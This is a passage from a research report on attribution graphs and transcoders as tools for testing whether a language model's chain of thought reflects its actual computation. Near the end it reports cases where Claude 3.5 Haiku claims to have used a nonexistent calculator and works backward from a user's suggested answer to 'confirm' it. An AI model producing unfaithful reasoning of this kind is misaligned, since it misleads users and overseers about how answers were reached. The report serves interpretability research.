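where $A_{ts}$ is the normalized weight of the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$, and $f_t$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose there are two Texas features. One gets 60% of its input from Dallas features and nothing from the other Texas feature. The other gets 10% from Dallas features and 75% from the first Texas feature. The edge from Dallas to Texas is then $(1 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.1)/1.25 = 0.5$, whereas a plain average would give 0.35. The second feature counts for less because it mostly repeats the first.

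Ameisen and colleagues also tried to automate the grouping, for example by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar edges. No method they tried produced all the groupings they needed, so they grouped the features by hand.

### Tracing back from "Austin"

With the groups in place, the investigator starts at the output and follows the strongest edges backward. In the Dallas graph, "Austin" gets input from a group of "say Austin" features, and also directly from the "Texas" and "say a capital" groups. Going further back, Lindsey and colleagues found three routes to the "say Austin" features:

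- "Dallas", with some help from "state", activates "Texas", which activates "say Austin".
- "capital" activates "say a capital", which activates "say Austin".
- "Dallas" activates "say Austin" directly.

The first two routes form the two-step path, in which the model works out the state and combines it with the request for a capital. The third is a shortcut that skips Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model performs genuine two-step reasoning alongside shortcut reasoning, and their interventions in the original model supported the claim that it uses Texas as an intermediate step.

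The reader has to decide which path in the graph to call the explanation. Suppose the model had explained its answer by writing that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The graph contains that path, so the explanation is accurate, but it is incomplete because it omits the shortcut. The edge weights give some idea of how much each path contributed, but the reader must still judge how large an omitted contribution can be before the explanation counts as unfaithful.

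The reader also decides what to leave out. In simplifying the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues left out a late feature that makes "Austin" less likely just when the model is about to output it. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't sure. They also left out what they call "boring" parts of circuits. In an addition problem, for example, many features represent only that the prompt involves numbers, or promote numbers in general. These features are necessary for the output, but they don't explain why the model produced one number rather than another.

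Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output their simplified diagrams account for, since the diagrams leave out boring but necessary features. Birardi and Paulo measured this for a public, human-annotated Gemma graph of the Dallas prompt. The annotation groups 21 features into five supernodes, and only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through them. Some of the other 70% no doubt passes through boring features, but the figure alone can't rule out that the annotator missed part of the mechanism.

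Lindsey and colleagues limited how far these choices could bias the results by fixing their labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions. This meant they could not redraw a group to make an experiment come out well.

### Time per graph

Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Validation can take longer. These times are for graphs that work, and they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If failures took as long as successes, a reader would spend four to eight hours for each success. The real figure is probably lower, because some failures are obvious early on, such as graphs dominated by error nodes.

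Beginners take longer to read a graph. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a blog post about the project that led to Birardi and Paulo's method, describes several days of printing out activations and annotating them by hand in an early attempt to understand the Dallas example.

The bigger problem for chains of thought is that a graph explains only one output token. A chain may have hundreds or thousands of tokens, too many to spend an hour on each. The investigator has to pick a few tokens where the stated reasoning might differ from the actual computation, such as an intermediate result that the rest of the argument depends on.

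### Graphs compared with guessing and testing

The main alternative is to guess the mechanism and test the guess directly. For the Dallas prompt, one could train a probe to detect which state a city belongs to. If the probe detects Texas while the model processes the prompt, the two-step account becomes more plausible. One could also vary the prompt without looking inside the model. If the model places a small town in the wrong state and then names that state's capital, it is probably using the state as an intermediate step.

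Both tests take little time and compute compared with training a dictionary of millions of features and reading graphs by hand, and they can cover hundreds of cities at once, while a graph covers one prompt. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by researchers from several AI companies and nonprofits, notes that purely behavioral experiments led to the discovery of many important phenomena, including unfaithful chains of thought. The review also gives an example where a graph's narrow view matters. Research on how models add has found evidence that they represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Graphs of the same task don't seem to recover this structure, and show separate features for different combinations of inputs instead.

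A probe can detect information that has no effect on the model's answer, so finding Texas with a probe doesn't show that the model used it to get to Austin. An attribution graph shows a possible path from Texas to Austin, but researchers still have to confirm it with an intervention.

The best argument for graphs is that one doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues note that the work of guessing and testing is the number of guesses times the work of each test, and that some mechanisms are hard to guess. A graph takes more work at the start but makes it quick to explore many ideas afterward. They believe they found mechanisms with graphs that they would not have guessed, but they call this a subjective judgment, since they did not write down their guesses in advance or run a blinded comparison. *The Circuits Research Landscape* lists a proper comparison as an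 open problem. Researchers could measure how long investigators using different tools take to get from a new behavior to a correct explanation.

Forming a hypothesis is easier than usual when testing whether a chain of thought is faithful, because the chain provides the first one. If a model writes that it identified the state first, an investigator can probe for the state. It therefore seems reasonable to start with probes and varied prompts. Graphs become more useful when those tests suggest that the stated step did not happen, because the investigator then has to find out what the model did instead, and the chain may offer no clue.

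### Automating the labels and groups

Since 2025, researchers have automated some of the reading. Birardi and Paulo use a language model to write four or five short prompts related to the original, such as "A state in the United States is Texas", and then record which tokens each feature is active on. Fixed rules label each feature based on this record. A feature that is always active on "Texas" becomes a Texas feature, and one that is active on small words just before "Austin" becomes a "say Austin" feature. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Because the rules are explicit, a researcher can check why any feature is in its group.

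On the Dallas prompt, this method grouped 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes. These carried 53% of the influence, compared with 30% for the human annotation. Birardi and Paulo then tested both groupings on prompts about the 49 other states. They suppressed the features for each state's city, state or capital and amplified the corresponding Dallas, Texas or Austin features. The model switched its answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 states with the automatic Dallas groups and for 38 with the human ones. Random features never produced the switch, and features picked only by their influence produced it at most 6 times.

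This shows that the automatic labels are related to what the features do. It doesn't show that the automatic grouping is better or even as good, because the suppressed features came from the automatic method in both cases, and a difference of two states is too small to mean much. The test was also lenient, since a state counted as a success if any of several combinations of features worked. Perhaps more interestingly, 21 features and 458 features did about equally well. Two quite different readings can pass the same test, so passing it is weak evidence that a reading is complete.

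The method also works much better in some domains than others. When the researchers tried every pair of states, 72.8% of the swaps succeeded. The rate was 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders, and 18.9% for painters' first names.

Patel and colleagues take a simpler approach and have a language model label and group the features. For each feature, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reads five text examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, and writes a short description. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges groups and drops irrelevant ones. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

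Two tests compared the results with human annotations of 15 Gemma graphs. In one, a language model was given a supernode's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the supernode. In the other, it had to identify the five passages out of ten that activate the supernode's features.

| Grouping | Correct feature chosen | Correct passages chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
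| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first test probably favors GPT-5 mini, because GPT-5 mini groups features by comparing their written descriptions and the test rewards groups whose descriptions match. A person may group features that have very different descriptions but play the same role in the graph, and would lose points for it.

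Patel and colleagues themselves show that a reading can score high and still be useless. They ran the method on about 200 addition problems, where earlier work had found that models calculate the last digit and the rough size of the sum along separate paths. Of the 1,885 supernodes that GPT-5 mini produced, only 12 had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism. Most had names like "plus sign" or "digit tokens". On a sample of 20 of these graphs, the supernodes still scored 87% on the feature test, because the groups were coherent even though they did not explain how the model adds.

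The method does well when the missing step has an obvious name. On 100 prompts like the Dallas one, it produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country 97 times. In two of the three failures, the right features were in the graph but the method didn't group them. In the third, the pruned graph contained none of the right features.

At this price, researchers can also search for graphs that are worth a person's time. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were, and read the top ten themselves. They found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph contained many features for rivers, though the prompt doesn't mention water, and when the model continued, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The model seems to have represented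 the river before naming it.

Neither method fully automates reading a graph. GPT-5 mini is given only the descriptions and the prompt, not the edges between features or their positions in the model. It can report that a graph contains Texas features, but a person still has to trace the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and notice the shortcut. Patel and colleagues cite a third method, from Arora and colleagues (2026), that uses the edges by clustering neurons with similar connections. A more ambitious option is an AI agent that reads the graph, forms a hypothesis and designs experiments to test it. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues listed this as an open question in 2025, including how well language models can interpret a graph.

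### Agreement between readers

Reading a graph takes so much judgment that two people might draw different conclusions from the same one. Neither Anthropic's papers nor the two on automatic grouping report a test of this. They also don't report whether people judge a model's answers or its stated reasoning better with a graph than without one. Ameisen and colleagues call the grouping process inherently somewhat subjective, and they invite readers to check how coherent the groups are instead of measuring it themselves.

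The closest evidence on how differently people read the same graph comes from comparing human annotations with software's. On one of Patel and colleagues' prompts, where the answer is the season after spring, GPT-5 mini made a "say summer" group, while the human annotator put seasons and other words for times of year into one broad group. A reader of GPT-5 mini's diagram would conclude that the model being studied had a specific answer in its middle steps, but a reader of the human's diagram might not. Each graph in this comparison has only one human annotation, so the results can't show how far two people would differ.

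There is some reason to expect graph readers to disagree. Young compared methods for judging whether a chain of thought relies on a hint and found agreement barely above chance for one type of hint, even though the judges only had to read plain text. One could test graph readers by giving several investigators the same unlabeled graphs and the model's written reasoning, then counting how often they agree on whether the reasoning is faithful.

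## Testing whether the model works as the graph says

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so its contents are only a hypothesis about the original model. The two models give the same output on the prompt, but they may reach it by different steps. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which those steps match. If a graph is not mechanistically faithful, a reader can misjudge whether a chain of thought reports the original model's actual reasoning.

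We have some reason to expect the graph's steps to match the model's. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, points out that a transcoder has to reproduce the output of every MLP layer, not just the model's final answer. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same data in memory after every step would probably be the same program. But a transcoder can still compute each layer's output differently from the model, and a cross-layer transcoder can compute it from features many layers back. Researchers therefore test the steps in the original model.

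### Intervening on the Dallas prompt

The test is an intervention. The investigator uses the graph to predict what will happen if certain features become stronger or weaker, makes that change in the original model, and compares. The original model has no features, but it does have MLP outputs, and the transcoder gives each feature's contribution to them. For a feature with activity $a$ and decoder vector $d$, the software changes the MLP output from $y$ to

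$$y' = y + (M - 1)\,a\,d$$

Setting $M = 0$ removes the feature's contribution, and setting $M = -1$ reverses it. If the feature was inactive on the prompt, the software adds its decoder vector at a strength the investigator chooses.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step path in the Dallas graph by inhibiting each group of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the main effects matched the graph. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". The model's answers also changed in sensible ways. It named other state capitals when "Dallas" was inhibited, and completed the sentence with something other than a capital when "say a capital" was inhibited.

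The researchers then tried replacing Texas with California. They identified a group of California features using a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, although the features for some places that are not US states had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into this circuit.

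A graph can also predict where in the text a change will matter. Haiku wrote a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit", to rhyme with "grab it", and the graph contained "rabbit" features at the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at each token position in turn. The change affected the last word only when they made it at the line break.

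### Constrained and iterative patching

Interventions are more complicated with cross-layer transcoders because each feature writes to many layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and the software adds its decoder vectors at both while the model runs. The change in layer 2 may already alter what the model computes in layer 3, so adding the layer 3 vector as well would count part of the feature's effect twice.

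Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, use the original run to calculate the changed MLP outputs for every layer in the range, and hold the outputs at those values. After the last layer in the range, the MLPs run normally and respond to the change. Attention patterns stay fixed throughout, as they do in the graph.

But some of the graph's predictions can't fail. Suppose the graph shows feature A exciting feature B, which excites feature C, which promotes the answer. The investigator inhibits A and holds the MLP outputs fixed up to the layer where B reads its input. B then weakens by exactly the amount the graph gives for the direct edge from A, because the software repeats the arithmetic it used to build the graph. Even if the investigator holds the outputs fixed only up to an earlier layer, the direct effect is nearly certain to match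 the graph. The informative result is whether C and the answer also change.

The alternative to constrained patching is iterative patching, which recalculates the features within the range so that a change in one can affect the next. It captures these knock-on effects only as the replacement model computes them, and the repeated encoding and decoding can make errors cascade. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph because the change is more precise.

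For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues treat effects on the model's output as the most important evidence. In the Dallas experiments, the output "Sacramento" is not guaranteed, although part of the drop in "Texas" may be.

Investigators also have a lot of freedom in how they intervene. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the output, so they use negative multiples of the features' original activity. In their acronym example, reversing the single feature for "say _A" had only a minor effect on the answer "DAG", and they needed a factor of −5 to get a clear effect. They suspect their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

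Researchers change whole groups of features partly because cross-layer features are often redundant. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) removed features one at a time from circuits in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and most removals had no effect. Changing a group strongly is more likely to affect the output, but it may also put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. The answer "Sacramento" is convincing mainly because disruption alone would be unlikely to produce the right capital for the injected U.S. state.

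On the addition prompt "36+59=", Haiku's graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change when features were suppressed, but did not reliably predict what it would change to. The graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. It kept the 9 in the tens place and gave the last digit that 9 + 9 would produce. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would produce a last digit of 2.

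### How well graphs predict the effects

The results of case studies might be due to luck, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph in turn and measured the change in later features. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical, was 0.72. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse.

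This result is good but probably overstates how well the graph predicts distant effects. Each intervention covered three layers, so direct effects on features within those layers would have agreed anyway. In a related test, a feature's total influence on the output predicted the effect of removing it better than its direct edge to the output did, and much better than its activity alone. This supports adding up indirect paths, as the influence matrix does.

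They also tested the local replacement model as a whole by making the same change in it and in the original model, then comparing how activity shifted in later layers. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalized squared error was about 0.4. Both measures got significantly worse over the following layers. The shifts diverged more in size than in direction, possibly because the local replacement model keeps its normalization denominators fixed while the original recalculates them.

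Larger dictionaries reproduce the MLP outputs more accurately, but, surprisingly, their responses were slightly less faithful in direction and much less faithful in size. A high replacement score is therefore not a sign that the steps are right.

Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level, with a lot of room for improvement. Their graphs are fairly reliable for a feature's effects a few layers later, but much less reliable for its effects many layers later. An investigator who wants to show that an early feature led to the answer should test the whole path between them, because confirming each link separately isn't enough.

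### Skipped steps

The best-understood failure is that a cross-layer transcoder can leave out an intermediate step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which grew out of the one-week project on shortcuts in training, demonstrates this with a tiny model whose steps are known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The model takes four inputs, each +1 (true) or −1 (false), and computes

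$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0, and if they are equal, both are 0. $g$ and $h$ depend on $c$ and $d$ in the same way. The second layer has a single neuron, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The model therefore needs two steps and can't produce the answer without the second neuron.

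The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no second-layer features at all. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph based on this transcoder would show the inputs leading separately to the intermediate values and to the answer, with no link from the intermediate values to the answer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same model recovered the second step.

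The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut. A feature that is already active in the first layer can write to more layers with only a small increase in the penalty, because the penalty depends on the length of all its decoder vectors concatenated. Concatenating four equally long vectors gives a vector only twice as long as each one, since lengths combine as in Pythagoras's theorem. Four separate features would incur four times the penalty of one. Because of the tanh in the penalty, the extra length adds even less for features that are already very active.

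It is harder to show that cross-layer transcoders skip steps in real language models, because nobody knows the models' true steps. The researchers found that a cross-layer transcoder trained on GPT-2 used more than three times as many features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way used about the same number in each. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Its training method fixes the total number of active features per token and lets the transcoder distribute them across layers. Most of the features went to the middle layers, which are the hardest to reproduce, but layer 3 received 13.8 features per token, well above the average of 10, although it is easy to reproduce. The last layer received 0.9. We would expect this pattern if early features replaced later ones, but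 it doesn't prove that the transcoders skip steps.

A more telling example comes from the MIT License, a standard software license that Gemma 2 has memorized, which includes the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The per-layer graph for "sell" includes features that are active on lists of present-tense verbs in all sorts of text. When the researchers inhibited these features, Gemma predicted "selling" instead, and the same intervention had a similar effect on a license they had made up. This graph suggests that the model applies general grammar to a text it knows. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to these features and connects "sell" almost directly to the earliest layers, which suggests pure memorization.

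The researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer graph could be correct and that the extra structure might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The intervention makes this less likely, though it shows only that the verb features can affect the output. The same ambiguity applies to the loop of Copenhagen and Denmark features that appears only in the per-layer graph.

Per-layer transcoders are not clearly more faithful overall. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders responded to a change in about the right direction equally often, but errors accumulated slightly faster in per-layer transcoders after several layers. Still, when a chain of thought mentions a step that a cross-layer graph lacks, it makes sense to look for the step in a per-layer graph too. A more direct test, suggested in the work on the Boolean model, is to block the later layer from using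 the intermediate result. If the model really works in two steps, it should then fail.

### Invented steps

A transcoder can also add a step that the original model doesn't have. Olah shows this with a model that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons per input:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned features that match these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder gained a new feature that recognizes this point and outputs the answer to it, and the three ordinary features for those positions changed to stay inactive on it. The new feature lets the transcoder handle the point with one active feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty, but the original model doesn't treat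 the point specially.

Real training text also contains a lot of repeated text, and language models do memorize some of it. A memorization feature in a graph might therefore reflect memorization in the original model or only in the transcoder. If a model calculates an answer that appears often in the transcoder's training data, the graph could wrongly show the model recalling it, and a truthful account of the calculation would look like a rationalization. These results come from a single-layer model, and Olah describes them as very preliminary.

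### A helix or a lookup table?

Arithmetic provides the clearest disagreement between attribution graphs and other methods. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) finds that language models represent a number $a$ as a helix, which combines its size with its position on several circles:

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

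On the circle with $T = 10$, numbers with the same last digit are at the same point. To add 36 and 59, a model can start at the point for 6 and rotate by nine tenths of a turn, which takes it to the point for 5. The circle with $T = 100$ gives 95. The paper calls this the Clock algorithm. In one model, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 construct the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 mostly read it and turn it into an answer. At some layers, a fit based on the nine values of the sum's helix described the model's activity better than a general-purpose fit with 27 dimensions.

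Attribution graphs of addition instead contain lookup-table features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues suggests that transcoders "shatter" geometric structures because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry.

Ameisen and colleagues give a reason why such narrow features might be necessary. A feature adds the contributions of the two numbers and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a single feature were active whenever the sum is 5, so that the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both exceed its threshold. The same four contributions also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of these totals must exceed the threshold too, and the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. A model built from units that work this way therefore needs an intermediate step between the separate numbers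 and a general "sum is 5" feature. This applies to simple neurons in the original model as well as to transcoder features.

They regard the two accounts as complementary. The graph's separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size resemble calculations on circles of different sizes. But some important features in their graphs, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit the circular description, and they acknowledge that some of the roughly periodic ones may be artifacts.

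More recent work has narrowed the gap. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. These neurons fall into groups with different periods. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) looked for them in three public transcoders and found features that closely copy them. Removing the contributions of these features lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Transcoders can therefore capture at least some of the periodic structure. It seems more likely that the lookup tables and the helix describe the same process at different levels than that one of them is wrong. However, an investigator with only the graph for a single sum would probably not discover the helix.

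### When an intervention changes the mechanism

Interpreting an intervention requires assuming that the model otherwise keeps working in the same way. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* that this assumption can fail. Without using attribution graphs, they studied how OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B adds three-digit numbers in its chain of thought. In one experiment, when they altered a number in the written working, the next number changed to match only 39.3% of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered one about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

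This could mean that the model often ignores its written steps, or that it relied on them until it noticed that one was wrong. To find out which, Kang and colleagues altered the model's internal activity, one layer at a time, instead of the text. For one of the addition steps, changes in layers 5 to 19 usually led the model to follow the altered number, while changes in earlier or later layers usually did not. The researchers suggest that the model checks its working in the early layers, and that a change in the middle layers comes too late for it to switch to another method.

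In a further experiment, they altered the text but forced the model to use attention patterns from unaltered problems. If the model normally avoids an altered number by attending elsewhere, this should make it follow that number more often, and it did. As a control, they used attention patterns from altered problems.

Attribution-graph experiments hold attention fixed, which should prevent this way of switching, but they therefore don't show what the model would do if its attention could change in response. Later MLP layers can also compensate for a change, and Ameisen and colleagues mention that inactive parts of the model may become active and dampen the effect. So if an investigator suppresses a step and the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the step, or it may have used it and then reached the same answer another way. A change in the answer is easier to interpret, provided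 it is the specific change the graph predicted.

### Proposed remedies

One idea is to train transcoders to respond to changes in the way the original layer does. Olah's proposal uses the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. Training would add a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2$$

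Computing this penalty in full would take a great deal of computation, but it can be estimated by comparing how the two layers respond in random directions. In the absolute-value example, the extra penalty removed the memorization feature, though it left some of the ordinary features slightly off. Olah warns that a transcoder could learn to lower the penalty artificially, using features that are barely active but have large weights, and that a perfect match may not even be desirable. When a concept is spread across ten neurons, the Jacobian also includes traces of the other concepts those neurons represent, which a good explanation should leave out.

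Existing transcoders are far from a perfect match. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians for a per-layer transcoder on Gemma 3 4B and found a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Features that copy a single neuron scored about as well on their own as the full transcoder, while the rest scored only about 0.05. The neuron-copying features were also the most likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

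They also found, in two public cross-layer transcoders, that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. This inference is a little hasty, because a concept that the model spreads over many neurons in several layers would produce the same pattern.

If the best features are copies of neurons, one could build the graph from the neurons themselves, which are certainly part of the model. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much worse than transcoders for this. But Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a simple linear correction for their output, and the resulting replacement model predicted the original model's next tokens better than transcoders did. Neurons still miss many specific concepts, however. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word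 phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, while the best neuron almost never was.

Another option is to replace the transcoder with a different kind of layer. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, use units that each apply a whole matrix to the input, instead of writing along one fixed direction:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

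The first factor determines whether unit $t$ is active, and $U_t V_t$ is its matrix. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions, while 50 of these units can respond in many more. In Anthropic's research model, the units' Jacobians matched the original layer's substantially better than those of transcoders with the same number of active units. The match also held up better in larger versions, while the transcoders' match got worse. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) independently proposed a similar design and also reports a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders. However, the graphs become harder to use, because a reader has to interpret the matrices as well as the features they connect, and some of the matrices have no clear meaning.

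There are simpler proposals for skipped steps in particular. One is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors separately, so that writing to four layers is penalized four times as much as writing to one. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, this made little difference to how features were distributed across layers. Another is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would also reduce the compute needed for training, but would still allow shortcuts within that range.

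Despite these problems, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found that transcoders matched a model's true features more closely than sparse autoencoders, the tool they replaced. It compared the two in a model built so that its true features were known. The transcoders' learned output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the autoencoders.

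## Checking written reasoning against the graph

Lindsey and colleagues compared three of Claude 3.5 Haiku's chains of thought with attribution graphs. All three problems ask for 5 times some number, rounded down to a whole number. In each answer Haiku writes "0." followed by an 8, and the researchers computed a graph for that 8. The graphs show that Haiku produced the digit in three different ways, only one of which matches its written reasoning.

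### Computing a square root

In one prompt, the user asked Haiku, "What is floor(5*(sqrt(0.64)))?" The user added, "I worked it out by hand and got 4, but want to be sure," and told the model to think step by step but be brief. Haiku wrote that the square root of 0.64 is 0.8, that 5 × 0.8 = 4, and that the user's calculation was correct.

In the graph, features for 64 and for taking square roots activate a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues labeled "sqrt(64) → 8", which promotes the 8. The model therefore did roughly what it wrote, except that it took the root of 64 rather than 0.64, because it had already written "0." and only the next digit remained. Calling the chain of thought unfaithful for leaving this out would be pedantic, but the verdict depends on how much detail one expects written reasoning to include.

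The user's 4 is correct here, so the model could have got 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5, and the written steps would have looked the same. The graph is evidence that it used the 64 instead.

### Inventing a cosine

The next prompt asked "What is floor(5cos(23423))?" and suggested no answer. Haiku noted that 23423 is a large number of radians and then wrote "Using a calculator, cos(23423) ≈ -0.8939". It multiplied this by 5 to get −4.4695 and rounded down to −5. The cosine is about 0.755, so Haiku's value has the wrong sign, and the correct answer is 3.

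Haiku had no calculator, so we can tell that its chain of thought is unfaithful without looking at a graph. The graph helps us check whether the model calculated the cosine in its layers and wrongly credited a calculator. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of such a calculation. Their simplified graph has only the zero that the model had just written and a group of features labeled "0.x". They conclude that the model seems to be guessing, and they call this bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making up an answer without regard for the truth.

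They also acknowledge that the model may have done some computation they couldn't see. The transcoder's errors leave room for one. And a guess can draw on real knowledge. Their example is that the cosine of a random angle tends to be close to 1 or −1. For a random angle $\theta$,

$$P(|\cos\theta| \ge c) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos c$$

so the first decimal is 9 about 29% of the time and 8 about 12% of the time, but 0 only about 6% of the time. A model that had picked up this pattern would favor 9 and then 8, and a reader might not recognize such a preference as a step in the graph.

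The wrong result is better evidence that Haiku guessed than the lack of a calculation in the graph, because a model that had calculated the cosine would probably have got the sign right. If Haiku had written 0.755, the same graph would be much harder to interpret, because the model might have calculated the number in a way that the transcoder failed to capture.

### Working backward from the user's answer

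The best-known prompt asks for the same cosine but adds that the user got 4 by hand. This time Haiku didn't mention a calculator. It wrote that a cosine lies between −1 and 1, that multiplying it by 5 gives a number between −5 and 5, and that floor means rounding down. Then it wrote that cos(23423) ≈ 0.8, that 5 × 0.8 ≈ 4, and that the answer was therefore 4, "confirming your calculation".

The graph for the 8 starts from the user's 4. Features for 4 and 5 lead to groups labeled "divide by 5" and "4/5 → 0.8", which promote the 8. The model did real arithmetic, but it worked backward from the 4 to a cosine that would produce it, even though its chain of thought presents the cosine as known and the 4 as the result.

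Lindsey and colleagues add that the "5" features come from both the 5 in the question and the model's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5". The model therefore used an earlier line of its chain of thought to work out which number it needed. Researchers often test a chain of thought by altering or deleting part of it and checking whether the answer changes. Such a test can show that the model relies on the chain, but this example suggests that a model can rely on its chain and still misdescribe what it is doing.

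Checking the numbers wouldn't have exposed the problem either. The true cosine, 0.755, rounds to 0.8, so a user with a calculator might well accept that step. The final answer is wrong only because of this rounding, because 5 × 0.755 is about 3.78, which rounds down to 3 rather than 4. If the angle is in degrees, the cosine is about 0.921 and the user's 4 is correct. In its summary of the research, Anthropic calls the hint incorrect, which assumes radians. That is the usual convention, and Haiku followed it when it had no hint.

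To test the graph, the researchers inhibited five groups of features in the original model, one group at a time: "4", "5", "divide by 5", "4/5 → 0.8" and "say 8". Without inhibition, Haiku gave 8 a probability of 67% and 9 a probability of 13%. In four of the five experiments, 8 dropped out of the six most likely tokens. The most likely token became 4 in three of these and 3 in the other. In the remaining experiment, 9 became the most likely token, at 45%, and the probability of 8 fell to 9%.

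So all five groups affect the output. The experiments are still less convincing than the one that changed the output from Austin to Sacramento, because the graph doesn't predict which digit should replace the 8. In the three experiments that produced a 4, the model may have copied the user's number once it could no longer divide it, but this is speculation. A more demanding test would replace the features for 4 with features for 3 and check whether the model then gives a cosine of 0.6.

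The researchers made that change in the prompt instead. They varied the answer that the user claimed to have found, in both the cosine problem and the square root problem:

| User's answer | Cosine Haiku wrote | Haiku's final answer | Square root Haiku wrote | Haiku's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |

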